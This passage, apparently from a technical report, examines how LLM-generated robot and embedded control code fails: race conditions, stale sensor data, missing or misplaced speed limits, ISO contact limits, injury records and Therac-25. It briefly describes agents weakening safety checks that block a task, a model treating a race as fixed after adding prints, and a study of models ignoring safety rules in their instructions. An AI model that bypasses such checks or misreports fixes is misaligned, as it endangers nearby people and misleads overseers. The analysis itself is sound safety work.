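In one case, the original code protected shared data with a mutex, a lock that only one thread can hold at a time, and a condition variable, which wakes a waiting thread when the data changes. The model replaced both with a semaphore, a counter that any thread can raise. On many real-time operating systems, a thread that holds a mutex temporarily inherits the priority of a more urgent thread waiting for that mutex. Semaphores don't provide this priority inheritance, so the urgent thread may wait much longer.

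In another, the original returned different results for an empty queue and a timeout, but the translation returned a general error for the timeout. A control program may need that distinction to tell whether a sensor has no new data or has stopped responding. The models also made timing mistakes in state machines, programs that move between defined states as events occur. One specification required the device to either reset itself or log a warning when a connection timer expired, depending on whether this was its first connection. The generated version changed state before checking that condition. Misplaced conditions like this appeared in 32% of 50 incorrect state machines.

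*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, October 2026) tested timing rules directly. LLM agents wrote programs for the ESP32, a common microcontroller, and the programs ran in an emulator connected to simulated equipment. One program controlled a pump and had to switch it off if no valid reading arrived for more than 1,000 milliseconds, while tolerating ordinary short gaps. Another controlled a pressure vessel and had to track the ages of its pressure and door readings separately. The hardest controlled a filter tank and had to get three clear readings in a row, wait at least 400 milliseconds before opening the drain, and start again if the water turned cloudy.

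In the main condition, an agent could build, run and test its program before submitting it once. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs, and its only failure was on the filter tank. No other model passed the filter tank in that condition. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card, passed 9 of 15 runs, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 8. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's pass rate is 70% to 99%.

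This is good evidence that a strong model can implement timing rules that someone has written down, but it doesn't show whether the resulting program would keep to them on a busy computer. The simulated equipment advances in fixed steps and gives identical results for identical inputs, so nothing arrives unexpectedly late. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that only real hardware can fully expose irregular sensor timing, communication delays and watchdog behaviour.

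An older study, *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (Abtahi and Azim, 2025), did report delays. Abtahi and Azim had models such as GPT-4 write firmware and then repair it after automated tests. They reported a longest execution time of 8.6 milliseconds and a variation in timing of 195 microseconds. They measured both in QEMU, an emulator that does not reproduce how long each instruction takes on a real chip, so the figures are weak evidence of how the firmware would behave on a device.

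### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

Two threads that each perform ten steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. Each test run covers only one of them, and repeated runs on the same lightly loaded computer tend to follow nearly the same order. A fault may appear only in an order that occurs when a message arrives within a particular few microseconds.

Suppose a race condition has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an error in each cycle of a loop that runs 50 times a second. A five-minute test runs 15,000 cycles and has a 1.5% chance of exposing the fault, while an eight-hour shift runs 1.44 million cycles and has a 76% chance. The code will probably pass every test and then fail on its first day of work. The overdoses caused by the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine showed that even years of apparently normal use do not rule out such a fault.

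Common ways of testing robot software also hide timing faults. A unit test usually calls a callback directly, without an executor, so neither the starved control loop nor the frozen service call can occur. Many simulators advance the simulated world only when the program issues its next command. If `find_person` takes 0.3 seconds, the simulated person stands still for that time. An agent that improves its program through repeated trials in such a simulator gets no signal that the program is too slow.

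Debugging a timing fault can also hide it, because extra logging or a debugger slows some threads more than others and changes the order in which they run. If a language model adds print statements to diagnose a race, the program may start working, and the model may then treat the race as fixed.

### Tools that find them

ThreadSanitizer, which comes with the Clang and GCC compilers, finds many races in C and C++ programs. It adds code that records memory accesses and locks as the program runs. It reports a race when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces one access to come before the other, even if the race causes no failure during that run. The program typically runs five to fifteen times slower with the tool, so engineers test with recorded sensor data instead of on a moving robot. ThreadSanitizer checks only the code that runs, and it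 would not find the frozen service call, because no two threads compete for the same memory there. It also does not check the logic of Python programs.

Model checking covers orders of events that no test produced. Casini and colleagues describe ready-made models of ROS 2 callbacks, message channels and executors for the model checker UPPAAL. An engineer enters how long each callback takes and how often messages arrive, and UPPAAL checks whether any callback can exceed its permitted delay or any queue can overflow. If so, it returns the exact sequence of events that leads there. The number of possible states grows very quickly with program size, which is why *CONCUR* uses so few threads and loops. The result also depends on the engineer entering accurate times. If the engineer entered too short a time for `find_person`, such as 5 milliseconds, the checker could approve `PersonFollower`.

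Latency tracing measures the actual delay between a sensor reading and the motor command it produces. The tracing software records when each message leaves a node and when each callback starts and ends, then reconstructs the path from reading to command. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* extends this to systems spread over several computers. The test should run on the robot's own computer with every camera, recorder and network connection active. Engineers need to look at the longest delays because a rare long delay has little effect on the average. A loop that takes 2 milliseconds in 999 cycles and 300 milliseconds in one averages 2.3 milliseconds.

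Tracing cannot show how a robot would handle a delay that did not occur in the test, but engineers can create one on purpose. A small relay node between the camera and `PersonFollower` could hold back one image in ten for half a second, deliver some out of order, and then stop sending images. The test passes if the robot slows down or stops within a set distance. Similarly, García-Carrasco and colleagues' hidden tests cut off the readings and check that the pump switches off.

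`PersonFollower` would fail because it keeps steering towards the last known position, however old it is. The natural fix is to store a time with each position and stop the robot if the position is too old. That time must be when the camera took the image. A program that instead records when `find_person` finished would treat an image from 1.3 seconds ago as new. If the camera has its own computer, that computer's clock must also agree with the one the program uses.

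Even a correct age check cannot run while its thread is processing an image or blocked in a service call. A thorough test therefore also includes freezing the whole node while the robot is moving slowly in an empty space, and measuring how far it rolls before something outside the node stops the wheels.

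## Missing and wrong safety limits

A program can compute the right position in the right frame, send it on time, and still move the robot too fast or too far for the people around it. Safety limits are meant to prevent this, but they fail in control code in four ways.

Generated code may lack a safety limit. The apple-seeking loop in *Code as Policies* has none, so in a room without apples the robot keeps going until something else stops it.

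The limit may have the wrong value. A speed that is acceptable for an arm with a padded gripper may be far too high once the gripper holds a screwdriver.

The program may apply the limit at the wrong point. This invented function clamps its target, which means that it replaces any coordinate outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one:

```python
def move_to(self, x, y, z):
    x = min(max(x, 0.20), 0.60)      # keep the target
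    y = min(max(y, -0.40), 0.40)     # inside a box
    z = min(max(z, 0.05), 0.50)      # above the table
    self.arm.go(x, y, z, seconds=0.5)
```

Every target lies inside the box, but nothing limits the arm's speed. Each move takes half a second, so longer moves are faster. A 5 cm move averages 0.1 metres per second, and an 80 cm move from one side of the box to the other averages 1.6. A test with only short moves would pass. If the arm interpolates joint angles instead of following a straight line, the gripper can also leave the box between two permitted points. Even when the code clamps speed, a limit of 0.25 metres per second on each of three axes allows 0.43 metres per second along the diagonal.

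Finally, an error handler or a later edit may bypass a correct limit:

```python
try:
    self.arm.go_to(target, max_speed=0.25)
except PlanningError:
    self.arm.go_to(target)           # try again, without the limit
```

The last line runs only when the planner rejects the slow movement, which may never happen in testing.

Revising code until a task succeeds can have the same effect. The first version of Ge and colleagues' pick-and-place tool blocked every attempt to pick up a shirt because it treated the shirt as a large rigid object. The programming agent then added a way to pinch cloth, with its own thickness checks. That change was right for a shirt, but an agent that treats every blocked action as a bug could weaken a check that protects someone's hand.

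### The near miss in Project Fetch

The runaway robot dog in Anthropic's first Project Fetch experiment, in August 2025, shows what happens when no limit catches a bad command. One team, using a program that Claude had largely written, told its robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds. That command would carry the robot five metres, but the team working without Claude was sitting at a table closer than that.

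The robot headed straight for the people at the table. The event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone. Ilie and colleagues call the cause an "all-too-human error of arithmetic". A person did make the distance error, but the program carried out the command as given, which left the organiser as the only protection.

Before starting, the program could have checked the distance by multiplying speed by time and comparing the result, five metres, with the free space ahead. If a team member had typed in the free space by hand, they could have made the same misjudgement again. A measurement from the robot's lidar would have been independent of that misjudgement, but getting usable lidar data was one of the day's tasks, and Ilie and colleagues do not say whether the team had managed it by then.

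*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a check of this kind. Before the robot carries out a model-generated move, the software looks for obstacles within a set distance of the robot and a set angle of its heading. If it finds one, it requests another command from the model, up to a limit on failed attempts. With a safety distance of one metre and a table four metres away, such a check would have let the robot dog set off. To prevent the near miss, the program would have had to check the whole five metres or repeat the check as the robot walked.

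An obstacle stop does the latter. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.55 metres to stop, so a program that brakes for anything within 1 metre would have stopped it with 0.45 metres to spare. However, a sensor that scans below the tabletop would detect only the table's legs.

Two cruder limits need no sensor. With a speed cap of 0.25 metres per second, the robot would have covered 1.25 metres in its five seconds. With a one-second limit on each command, it would have walked one metre and then waited for the operator to send another. Either limit would take a few lines of code, but the robot would still reach a table closer than those distances.

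### Where the values come from

The robot's data sheet lists its maximum speeds, reach and payload. These are the machine's limits and have little to do with what a person can tolerate. Position limits depend on the workspace, such as the height of the table, the distance to the wall and the places where people stand. Someone has to measure these, and they change when the table is moved.

Limits for contact with people come mainly from two ISO documents. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has a first part for manufacturers and a second for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a workplace. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added limits on the force and pressure a robot may apply to 29 regions of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions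 of ISO 10218 and reports that the 2025 edition includes these contact limits unchanged in an annex and newly requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

The limits are set at the onset of pain, which is below the threshold of injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured when slow, steady pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, except on the skull, forehead and face.

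A robot program usually sets a speed, not a contact force, so an engineer has to convert one into the other. The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. If m_R is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, m_H the effective mass of the body part, k the stiffness of the tissue and F the permitted force, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = F · √((1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k).

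A lighter arm or softer tissue allows a higher speed. In one set of collision tests, *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used a force limit of 280 newtons and an effective mass of 5.6 kg for a human arm. It used 0.5 metres per second as the borderline speed, at which the calculated force exceeds the limit in some robot postures.

### How impact energy grows with speed

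The kinetic energy of a moving robot is

K = ½ · m_R · v².

ISO/TS 15066 approximates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Zanella and colleagues put this at about 5.5 kg for a Franka arm with no gripper or load. At that mass, the arm's kinetic energy is 0.17 joules at 0.25 metres per second, 0.69 joules at 0.5 and 2.8 joules at 1. A speed limit set at twice the correct value therefore allows four times the intended energy.

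The tissue absorbs less of that energy if the person can recoil. The specification lists a forearm's effective mass as 2 kg. If the robot arm hits a free forearm at 1 metre per second, the tissue absorbs at most m_H / (m_R + m_H) of the energy, or about 0.7 joules, at the moment of greatest compression. If the forearm is against a wall and cannot move away, the tissue may absorb all 2.8 joules. In this model, trapping the forearm increases the maximum energy absorbed by as much as nearly doubling the speed would.

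Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the same arm. The first column below gives the average limit over many postures for a person who can recoil. The second uses the stricter limits for someone who might be trapped and the specification's approximate robot mass.

| Body region | Free to recoil | Possibly trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 0.28 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
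| Lower legs | 0.83 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A constant such as `MAX_SPEED = 1.0` could therefore be reasonable for a free forearm, three times too high for trapped fingers and ten times too high for a face against a wall. The right value depends on where people sit and what is behind them, and this information may not be available to the model writing the program. The value also depends on the tool. When pressure is the binding limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so replacing a broad gripper with a narrow one can make a correct limit too high even if the code stays the same.

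Even a value taken from the standard may be unsafe. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. This limit is higher than both of Zanella and colleagues' figures for the face. Zanella and colleagues also argue that the specification can underestimate the risk to someone who is trapped, because its formula still assumes that the body part can move away.

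The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the arm, tool, task and surroundings together. A newly generated program can change the path, the speed and the object in the gripper, so an integrator's earlier contact measurements may no longer apply. Under code as policy, this could happen with every instruction. Integrators can't repeat the measurements each time, so the practical option is to measure the worst case and hold every program to the resulting limits.

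Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition also calls for checksums on the safety settings to reveal changed values. A speed constant in a generated Python file has no such protection, and a model can rewrite it along with the surrounding code. The standard covers industrial robots in ordinary manufacturing settings and excludes consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. Developers of household robots can still use the contact values, but the standard does not require it.

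### Why generated code tends to lack limits

People seldom put safety limits in a prompt. "Put the cup on the shelf" gives no maximum speed, which an experienced engineer would supply from knowledge of the workplace. A model can also fill the gap, as Tripathi and colleagues show. Their fixed prompt for a simulated wheeled robot told the model to slow down for large errors and to stop and turn when blocked, but it gave no speeds or distances. After one run with GPT-5.2 produced a controller that failed its tests, a second model added numbers to the prompt, without units. It set a default speed of 3.2, allowed up to 4.2 in open space, and capped speed at 2.4 when clearance was small. It also required the robot to stop and turn if the forward sensor reading fell below 0.45.

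In the failed tests, the robot had made too little progress and had not reached its goal, and the code had violated coding rules twice. The tests had reported no collisions. The new speeds and distances were simply the values that let the robot reach its goal on a map where nothing moves. They may be sensible, but no test checked them with a person stepping into the robot's path.

Benchmarks that score only task success do little to reward better safety limits, and those that also score completion time can favour a dangerously fast arm. Ge and colleagues compare their system with tests by Robocurve, which ran GPT-6 Astra on real arms with a 25% speed cap. Robocurve's arms took an average of 2.5 minutes to put a block in a bowl, compared with about one minute for Ge and colleagues' arms. Ge and colleagues caution that the speed cap affects the comparison, but a ranking by time alone would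 penalise Robocurve for using it.

Putting the limits in the prompt helps, but compliance still depends on the model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests models that operate a robot by calling functions, with safety rules in their instructions. One rule caps movement at 30% speed when a person is less than a metre away. The paper grades responses on a four-level scale because models can follow a rule partially. Moving at 50% speed under that cap counts as undercompliance, and moving at full speed with a person 30 cm away counts as a full violation. Models can also be too cautious. Ordinary code that enforces the cap produces none of these deviations.

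### Safety scripts that run cleanly and give wrong answers

None of these studies counts how often generated robot programs lack a safety limit or contain a wrong one. The closest figures come from construction. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) tested generated scripts for safety calculations, such as whether a trench needs shoring or how much load a scaffold can bear. These scripts do not control robots, but each has to apply a numerical limit that protects people, often without all the necessary information.

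Uddin had a language model write 150 requests, 50 each in the style of a safety manager, a foreman and a construction worker. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every request once, producing 450 Python scripts. Uddin ran every script and had another model grade it against US workplace safety rules. Two software developers graded a sample of 90 scripts by hand, and their grades closely matched the model's.

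Of the 450 scripts, 384 (85%) ran without an error, but 174 of those (45%) contained wrong safety logic. The rate was 56% for GPT-4o-mini, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An example of such a mistake in Uddin's grading guide is a scaffold calculation that uses a safety factor of two where the rules require four. Someone who ran such a script would get no warning that the answer was wrong. Only 16% of all the scripts contained any error handling, and 32% did not output whether the situation was safe, for instance because they printed only a number.

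The scripts also contained invented values for missing data, such as the most stable type of soil when the request did not mention soil. This happened in 65% of the scripts for the safety manager, 82% for the foreman and 87% for the worker. Those rates are weak evidence of what models do by default, because the models were instructed to "hardcode realistic test variables for any missing information". Uddin attributes the differences between the three users partly to informal language. But the requests in the worker's style also left out essential values by design, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tone from that of missing information.

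The 45% error rate is stronger evidence, since no one asked the models for wrong thresholds. But it comes from small, older models that wrote each script in one attempt, and current models would probably do better. Uddin recommends that models only interpret the request and pass the values to calculations that experts have checked. For robots, the equivalent is a tested motion function with its limits built in, which generated code can call but not edit.

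### Clamps, trajectory checks and speed caps

Some research systems already put limits around generated code. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, where a model rewrites the controller of a simulated arm between attempts, the surrounding software clamps every command, keeping position changes between −2 and 2 and gripper commands between −1 and 1. If the new controller does not compile or start, the software reverts to the last one that worked. If the controller raises an error during a step, the software sends a command of zero.

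Whether it is safe to clamp commands or send zeros after an error depends on how the robot's controller interprets the values. Clamping the change in position per step limits speed to a known value only if the step rate is known. A limit of one centimetre per step allows 0.2 metres per second at 20 steps per second and 0.5 at 50. A command of zero stops an arm that takes changes in position, but it could send an arm that takes absolute positions towards the origin of its coordinate frame, which is often inside its own base. If a model copies an error handler written for the first kind of arm to the second, an error could cause a sudden movement instead of a stop.

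Clamping also hides the mistake. Suppose a script commands the arm to carry a part to a point 90 cm away, and the clamp shortens this to 60 cm. The arm stops there without reporting an error, the script opens the gripper, and the part falls 30 cm short of the bin, perhaps onto someone's hand. Rejecting the command would have stopped the script and exposed the fault. Clamping suits small corrections in a fast control loop, but rejection is usually better for a whole movement.

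A command within its limits can still make a robot hit something. The final controller in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* failed 9% of the time at stacking one cube on another. In each failure, the gripper's fingers touched the lower cube on the way down and pushed it aside, although the software had clamped every command. The clamp limited the size of each step but did not account for objects in the way, and it would not account for a person's hand on the table either.

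Checking the whole trajectory catches more. *RoboCritics* (2026) examines the motion a generated program produces for excessive joint speeds and for places where two parts of the arm come close enough to pinch someone. It returns the findings to the model, which might add a command to slow down. The speed check gives a warning above a recommended safe speed and an error above the robot's maximum, so a speed that could hurt someone may produce only a warning.

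The threshold of a safety check matters as much as the check itself. *Alpha* (2026) monitors a simulated arm 240 times a second and counts a collision as violent when the force exceeds 3,000 newtons, which is above the 2,000 to 2,600 newtons that ordinary grasps produce in its simulator. That threshold is reasonable for telling crashes from grasps in a simulation of blocks, but it is more than ten times the 280-newton limit in the electronic-skin experiment. Anyone who reused the monitor on a real arm would need a different threshold.

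Engineers can also limit speed or energy directly, whatever program is running. Zanella and colleagues describe safety filters, which change each command as little as possible while keeping the robot within its limits. Such a filter can account for the arm's posture, which affects its effective mass. But a fixed limit that assumes contact could happen at any moment slows the arm even in an empty room. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites methods that impose contact limits only when a person is near and otherwise keep enough distance for the robot to stop in time. These methods let the robot move faster, but they fail if the sensors miss the person.

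Ge and colleagues' system checks the full trajectory before the arm moves, including the approach from its current position, and refuses a motion that breaks its constraints. On the real arms, the geometric model used for these checks contains only the robot and the table. The system also accepts a camera observation up to 120 seconds old if the robot has not moved since. If someone reached for the block a minute after the last observation, the planned path would still pass every check, and the arm would descend on their hand.

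## How a software defect becomes an injury

A faulty program that drives a robot arm downward injures someone only if a person is within reach and no working safeguard stops the arm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, in which a hazard becomes a hazardous situation only when a person is exposed to it.

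Suppose a defect issues a dangerous command λ times an hour, someone is within reach for a fraction e of the time, and the protection fails with probability q. The expected rate of injury is then at most

r = λ · e · q.

If the code issues one dangerous command every 1,000 hours, someone is within reach 5% of the time, and the protection fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the injury rate r is one per two million hours.

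This calculation assumes the three factors are independent, but often they aren't. When an arm hesitates or drops a part, somebody walks over to look. If the defect's symptom brings a person into reach every time, e rises from 0.05 to 1 and the rate is 20 times higher. A defect can also disable the protection, as the service call described earlier does when it freezes the node that should stop the arm.

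### Ranking four defects

Engineers can rank defects by scoring each from 1 to 3 on severity, exposure and the chance of going unnoticed, then multiplying the scores. A severity of 1 means a bruise, and 3 means a permanent injury or death. Exposure is how often someone is within the robot's reach when the defect takes effect. The chance of going unnoticed is 1 if the defect shows up on the first run, and 3 if the robot looks normal until the accident.

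The table applies this to defects from the earlier sections, assuming a powerful robot in a shared space with no protection outside the program.

| Defect | Severity | Exposure | Unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency: a service call freezes the node that should stop the arm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Limits: an error handler retries a movement without the speed limit | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
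| Timing: `PersonFollower` steers by images up to 1.3 seconds old | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Units: degrees passed as radians make a wheeled base spin almost five times | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

These scores are judgments, and their products only show the order of severity, so a defect scoring 18 is not one and a half times as bad as one scoring 12. The order applies to these individual defects, not to their categories. The unit error comes last because the programmer sees the base spinning on the first run, but a 10% scale error would score higher because it would go unnoticed.

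The frozen service call ranks first because the arm moves as intended, so every demonstration succeeds and the defect matters only when someone approaches. If the arm were behind a fence with a gate switch that cuts the motors, the defect would rank near the bottom, because the switch works without the node.

### What injury records show

Injury records describe where people were and what they were doing, but contain almost no information about software. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched official records for words such as "robot" and found 41 deaths. In 32 of them (78%), the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 cases, and 12 of these involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. So malfunctions do bring people within a robot's reach. One worker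 was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyses 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 46% happened during operation, often while someone was removing a foreign object or checking products without stopping the robot properly. Another 43% happened during maintenance. The paper attributes 237 accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions, which include operating errors, malfunctions and breakdowns. This division can hide a software defect. If a robot restarts unexpectedly and hits someone inside its cell, an investigator may record "access to dangerous places" without asking why the robot restarted.

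*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection and the least detailed. It covers 1,076 claims, each with one to three sentences about what happened. Of these claims, 85% involved no more than seven days off work. In 202 cases the robot had no power, so no program could have moved it. In another 352, reviewers couldn't tell whether the power was on.

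| Records | Maintenance | Guarding | Unexpected start-up | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne: 41 US deaths | At least 59% | Cell, cage or curtain mentioned in 24% | No count | No count |
| Lee and colleagues: 369 Korean accidents | 43% | No count; "access to dangerous places" was the direct cause in 40% | No count | No count |
| Suresh and colleagues: 1,076 Ohio claims | No count | No cage in 31%, unknown in 55% | No count | No count |

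None of these studies reports what share of cases software caused, so they cannot show whether it is a rare or common cause. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined 77 accidents from US severe injury reports and called for more structured and detailed descriptions. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that robot injuries have no standard classification code and that injury databases lack detail on how incidents happened.

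Two US cases show how little information an investigator would have for tracing an injury to software. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a worker who entered a robot cell in June 2017 to adjust guide rails. The robot "cycled" and pinned the worker against a conveyor, puncturing the worker's chest. The summary is consistent with a colleague pressing a button, a sensor tripping, or a race condition in the program.

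In the other, from March 2018, nothing points to a defect, but even a correct program can kill a person if nothing detects them. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who adjusted a sensor, had the operator restart the cell, and watched two normal cycles from inside the cell. During the third, he stepped into one robot's area and the arm came down on his head.

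### Therac-25

The best-documented deaths from race conditions involve the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events.

The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode.

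In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator typed `x` for X-rays, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to `e` for electrons. Meanwhile, another part of the program was setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits throughout, but because of a misplaced flag it checked only while setting the first magnet. The operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, so the program did not detect it. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray strength.

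The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. Operators saw such messages often and could continue by pressing one key, so this operator pressed it. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second instead of the prescribed 180. The same fault harmed a second patient in Tyler three weeks later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it at first because they typed too slowly. The hospital's physicist and the operator had to practise the edit until they could trigger the message at will.

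A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program added one to a one-byte variable to indicate that the turntable's position needed checking. Zero meant that no check was needed, but the variable returned to zero on every 256th addition. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable out of place.

The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25 and could also produce the dangerous command with a patient under the beam. Its independent circuits and mechanical interlocks shut off the beam, so the fault blew fuses but hurt nobody. AECL left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software partly carried over from earlier machines.

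AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had excluded programming errors. After the accidents in Tyler, Texas, the company first asked hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

The same thing could happen with generated code. An agent may develop a script on an arm whose firmware stops it on contact, and the script may build up a good record because the firmware stops the arm when the script's errors cause a collision. If someone then copies the script to a cheaper arm without that firmware, the script will still have those errors, but the arm won't stop on contact.

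### No documented injury from generated code

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a robot injury to generated control code. The closest documented event is the near miss in Project Fetch, which Ilie and colleagues attribute to a person's arithmetic error. In June 2026, Herda reported in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* that a Unitree G1 humanoid had kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, but left open who or what was to blame.

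The lack of injuries attributed to generated code is weak evidence that such code is safe. Few generated programs have run near the public so far, and injury records with no place for software causes don't show who or what wrote the software either.

An accident in Orlando shows how ordinary errors in coordinate frames and limits can combine to injure someone. There is no sign that AI was involved. On 21 December 2024, a company launched 500 small drones for a light show over a lake. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the operators had not sent the drones the file with the final flight paths. The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which placed the geofence (the boundary that drones must not cross) too close to the audience, and the fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1. Drones collided, and one hit a child in the face and chest.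 According to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*, the boy was seven and needed surgery.

A 7-degree rotation moves a point 50 metres from the pivot by about 6 metres. The error moved both the flight paths and the fence, so the fence could not serve as an independent check on the show's position. A separate survey of the boundary, made from the audience's side, would have exposed the mismatch before take-off.

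### Protection outside the program

According to IRSST, Quebec's institute for occupational health research, ISO 13849-1 defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk to a person. An emergency stop is the usual example. A safety function can protect against defects in generated code only if it works whatever that code does. It therefore needs its own sensors or measurements and its own way to stop the motors, and the model must not be able to change its settings.

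An emergency stop can cut power at once, or brake the robot under control and then cut power. It works only if someone is watching and can reach the button. If that person takes one second to react, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it starts to brake. Designers therefore treat the button as a backup for other protection.

A watchdog reacts faster but detects only missing signals, not wrong commands that arrive on time. Programmers can also accidentally defeat it by sending the "still alive" signal from a separate thread, which keeps sending it after the control loop has stopped.

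Safety-rated speed monitoring measures the speed of the joints or the tool on two channels, independently of the commands sent to the arm. It stops the arm if either channel finds a speed above the limit or if the two disagree. This would catch the retry without a speed limit, or a timing or unit error that made the arm move too fast. It would not catch a slow movement to the wrong place. For that, the safety controller needs position limits, or a laser scanner that slows and stops the robot as a person approaches.

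Many arms also detect collisions, which limits the damage after contact. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes how the German Aerospace Center tested sharp tools, such as screwdrivers and knives, on lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection and automatic stopping, the tools penetrated deeply.

All of these layers work by stopping the robot. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), can instead switch to a backup controller. A complex controller, which doesn't have to be verified, runs the robot most of the time. A simple controller that engineers have verified runs alongside it. A small switching program checks the robot's state every cycle and, if needed, hands control to the simple controller while it can still bring the robot to safety.

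For a mobile robot, the simple controller might only brake. The complex controller may keep control only while the free distance ahead exceeds the stopping distance, calculated as before. The reaction time in this calculation is the longest possible delay between a check and the start of braking. At 1 metre per second, with a 0.1-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the switch must happen before the free distance falls to 0.35 metres. If the robot could speed up during the delay, the calculation must use the highest speed it could reach. Any other errors in the complex controller, including errors in units and frames, do not affect the braking rule because the rule does not use that controller's results.

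This suits generated code well, since engineers have to verify only the brake and the switch, and a model can rewrite the rest freely. But the design works only if the free distance is correct. If the switch gets it from the same faulty transform or the same late images as the generated program, both will be wrong. A recoverable state is also much harder to define for an arm holding a hot pan than for a base that can just stop.

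### Performance level d

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone. For level d, the rate is at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. On a single machine running continuously, that averages one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years.

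A dangerous failure is unlikely in any one robot, but a fleet of ten thousand, each working 4,000 hours a year, would have between 4 and 40 such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a dangerous command while a person is within reach, before anyone notices the fault.

Designers choose the performance level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Serious possible injury and frequent exposure call for level d if people have some chance of escape and level e if they don't. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default for industrial robots, with a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function.

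To earn such a rating by running without accidents, a generated program would need about three million hours with no dangerous failures, or some 340 years on one robot. That would show with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous failures is below one in a million hours. Any edit to the program would mean starting the test again. A fleet would accumulate the hours faster, but code as policy generates a new program for every task, each of which would need its own test. The strongest practical argument for protection outside the program is that engineers can assess a speed monitor once and keep it fixed.

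A low failure rate doesn't mean the speed limit is safe. A level-d monitor set to 1 metre per second will very reliably allow that speed, even beside someone's face. The failure rate also mainly describes random hardware faults. For mistakes in the safety software itself, the standard requires a development process with specifications, reviews and tests, and does not assign the code a failure rate.

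### SafeGate, a check before execution

SafeGate, a system by Obi and colleagues, is designed to stop dangerous requests before a model turns them into a plan or code. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user and what the robot can do. It checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the level of the task, the surroundings and the user. It must also list missing facts, such as what is in a bottle the robot has been asked to fetch.

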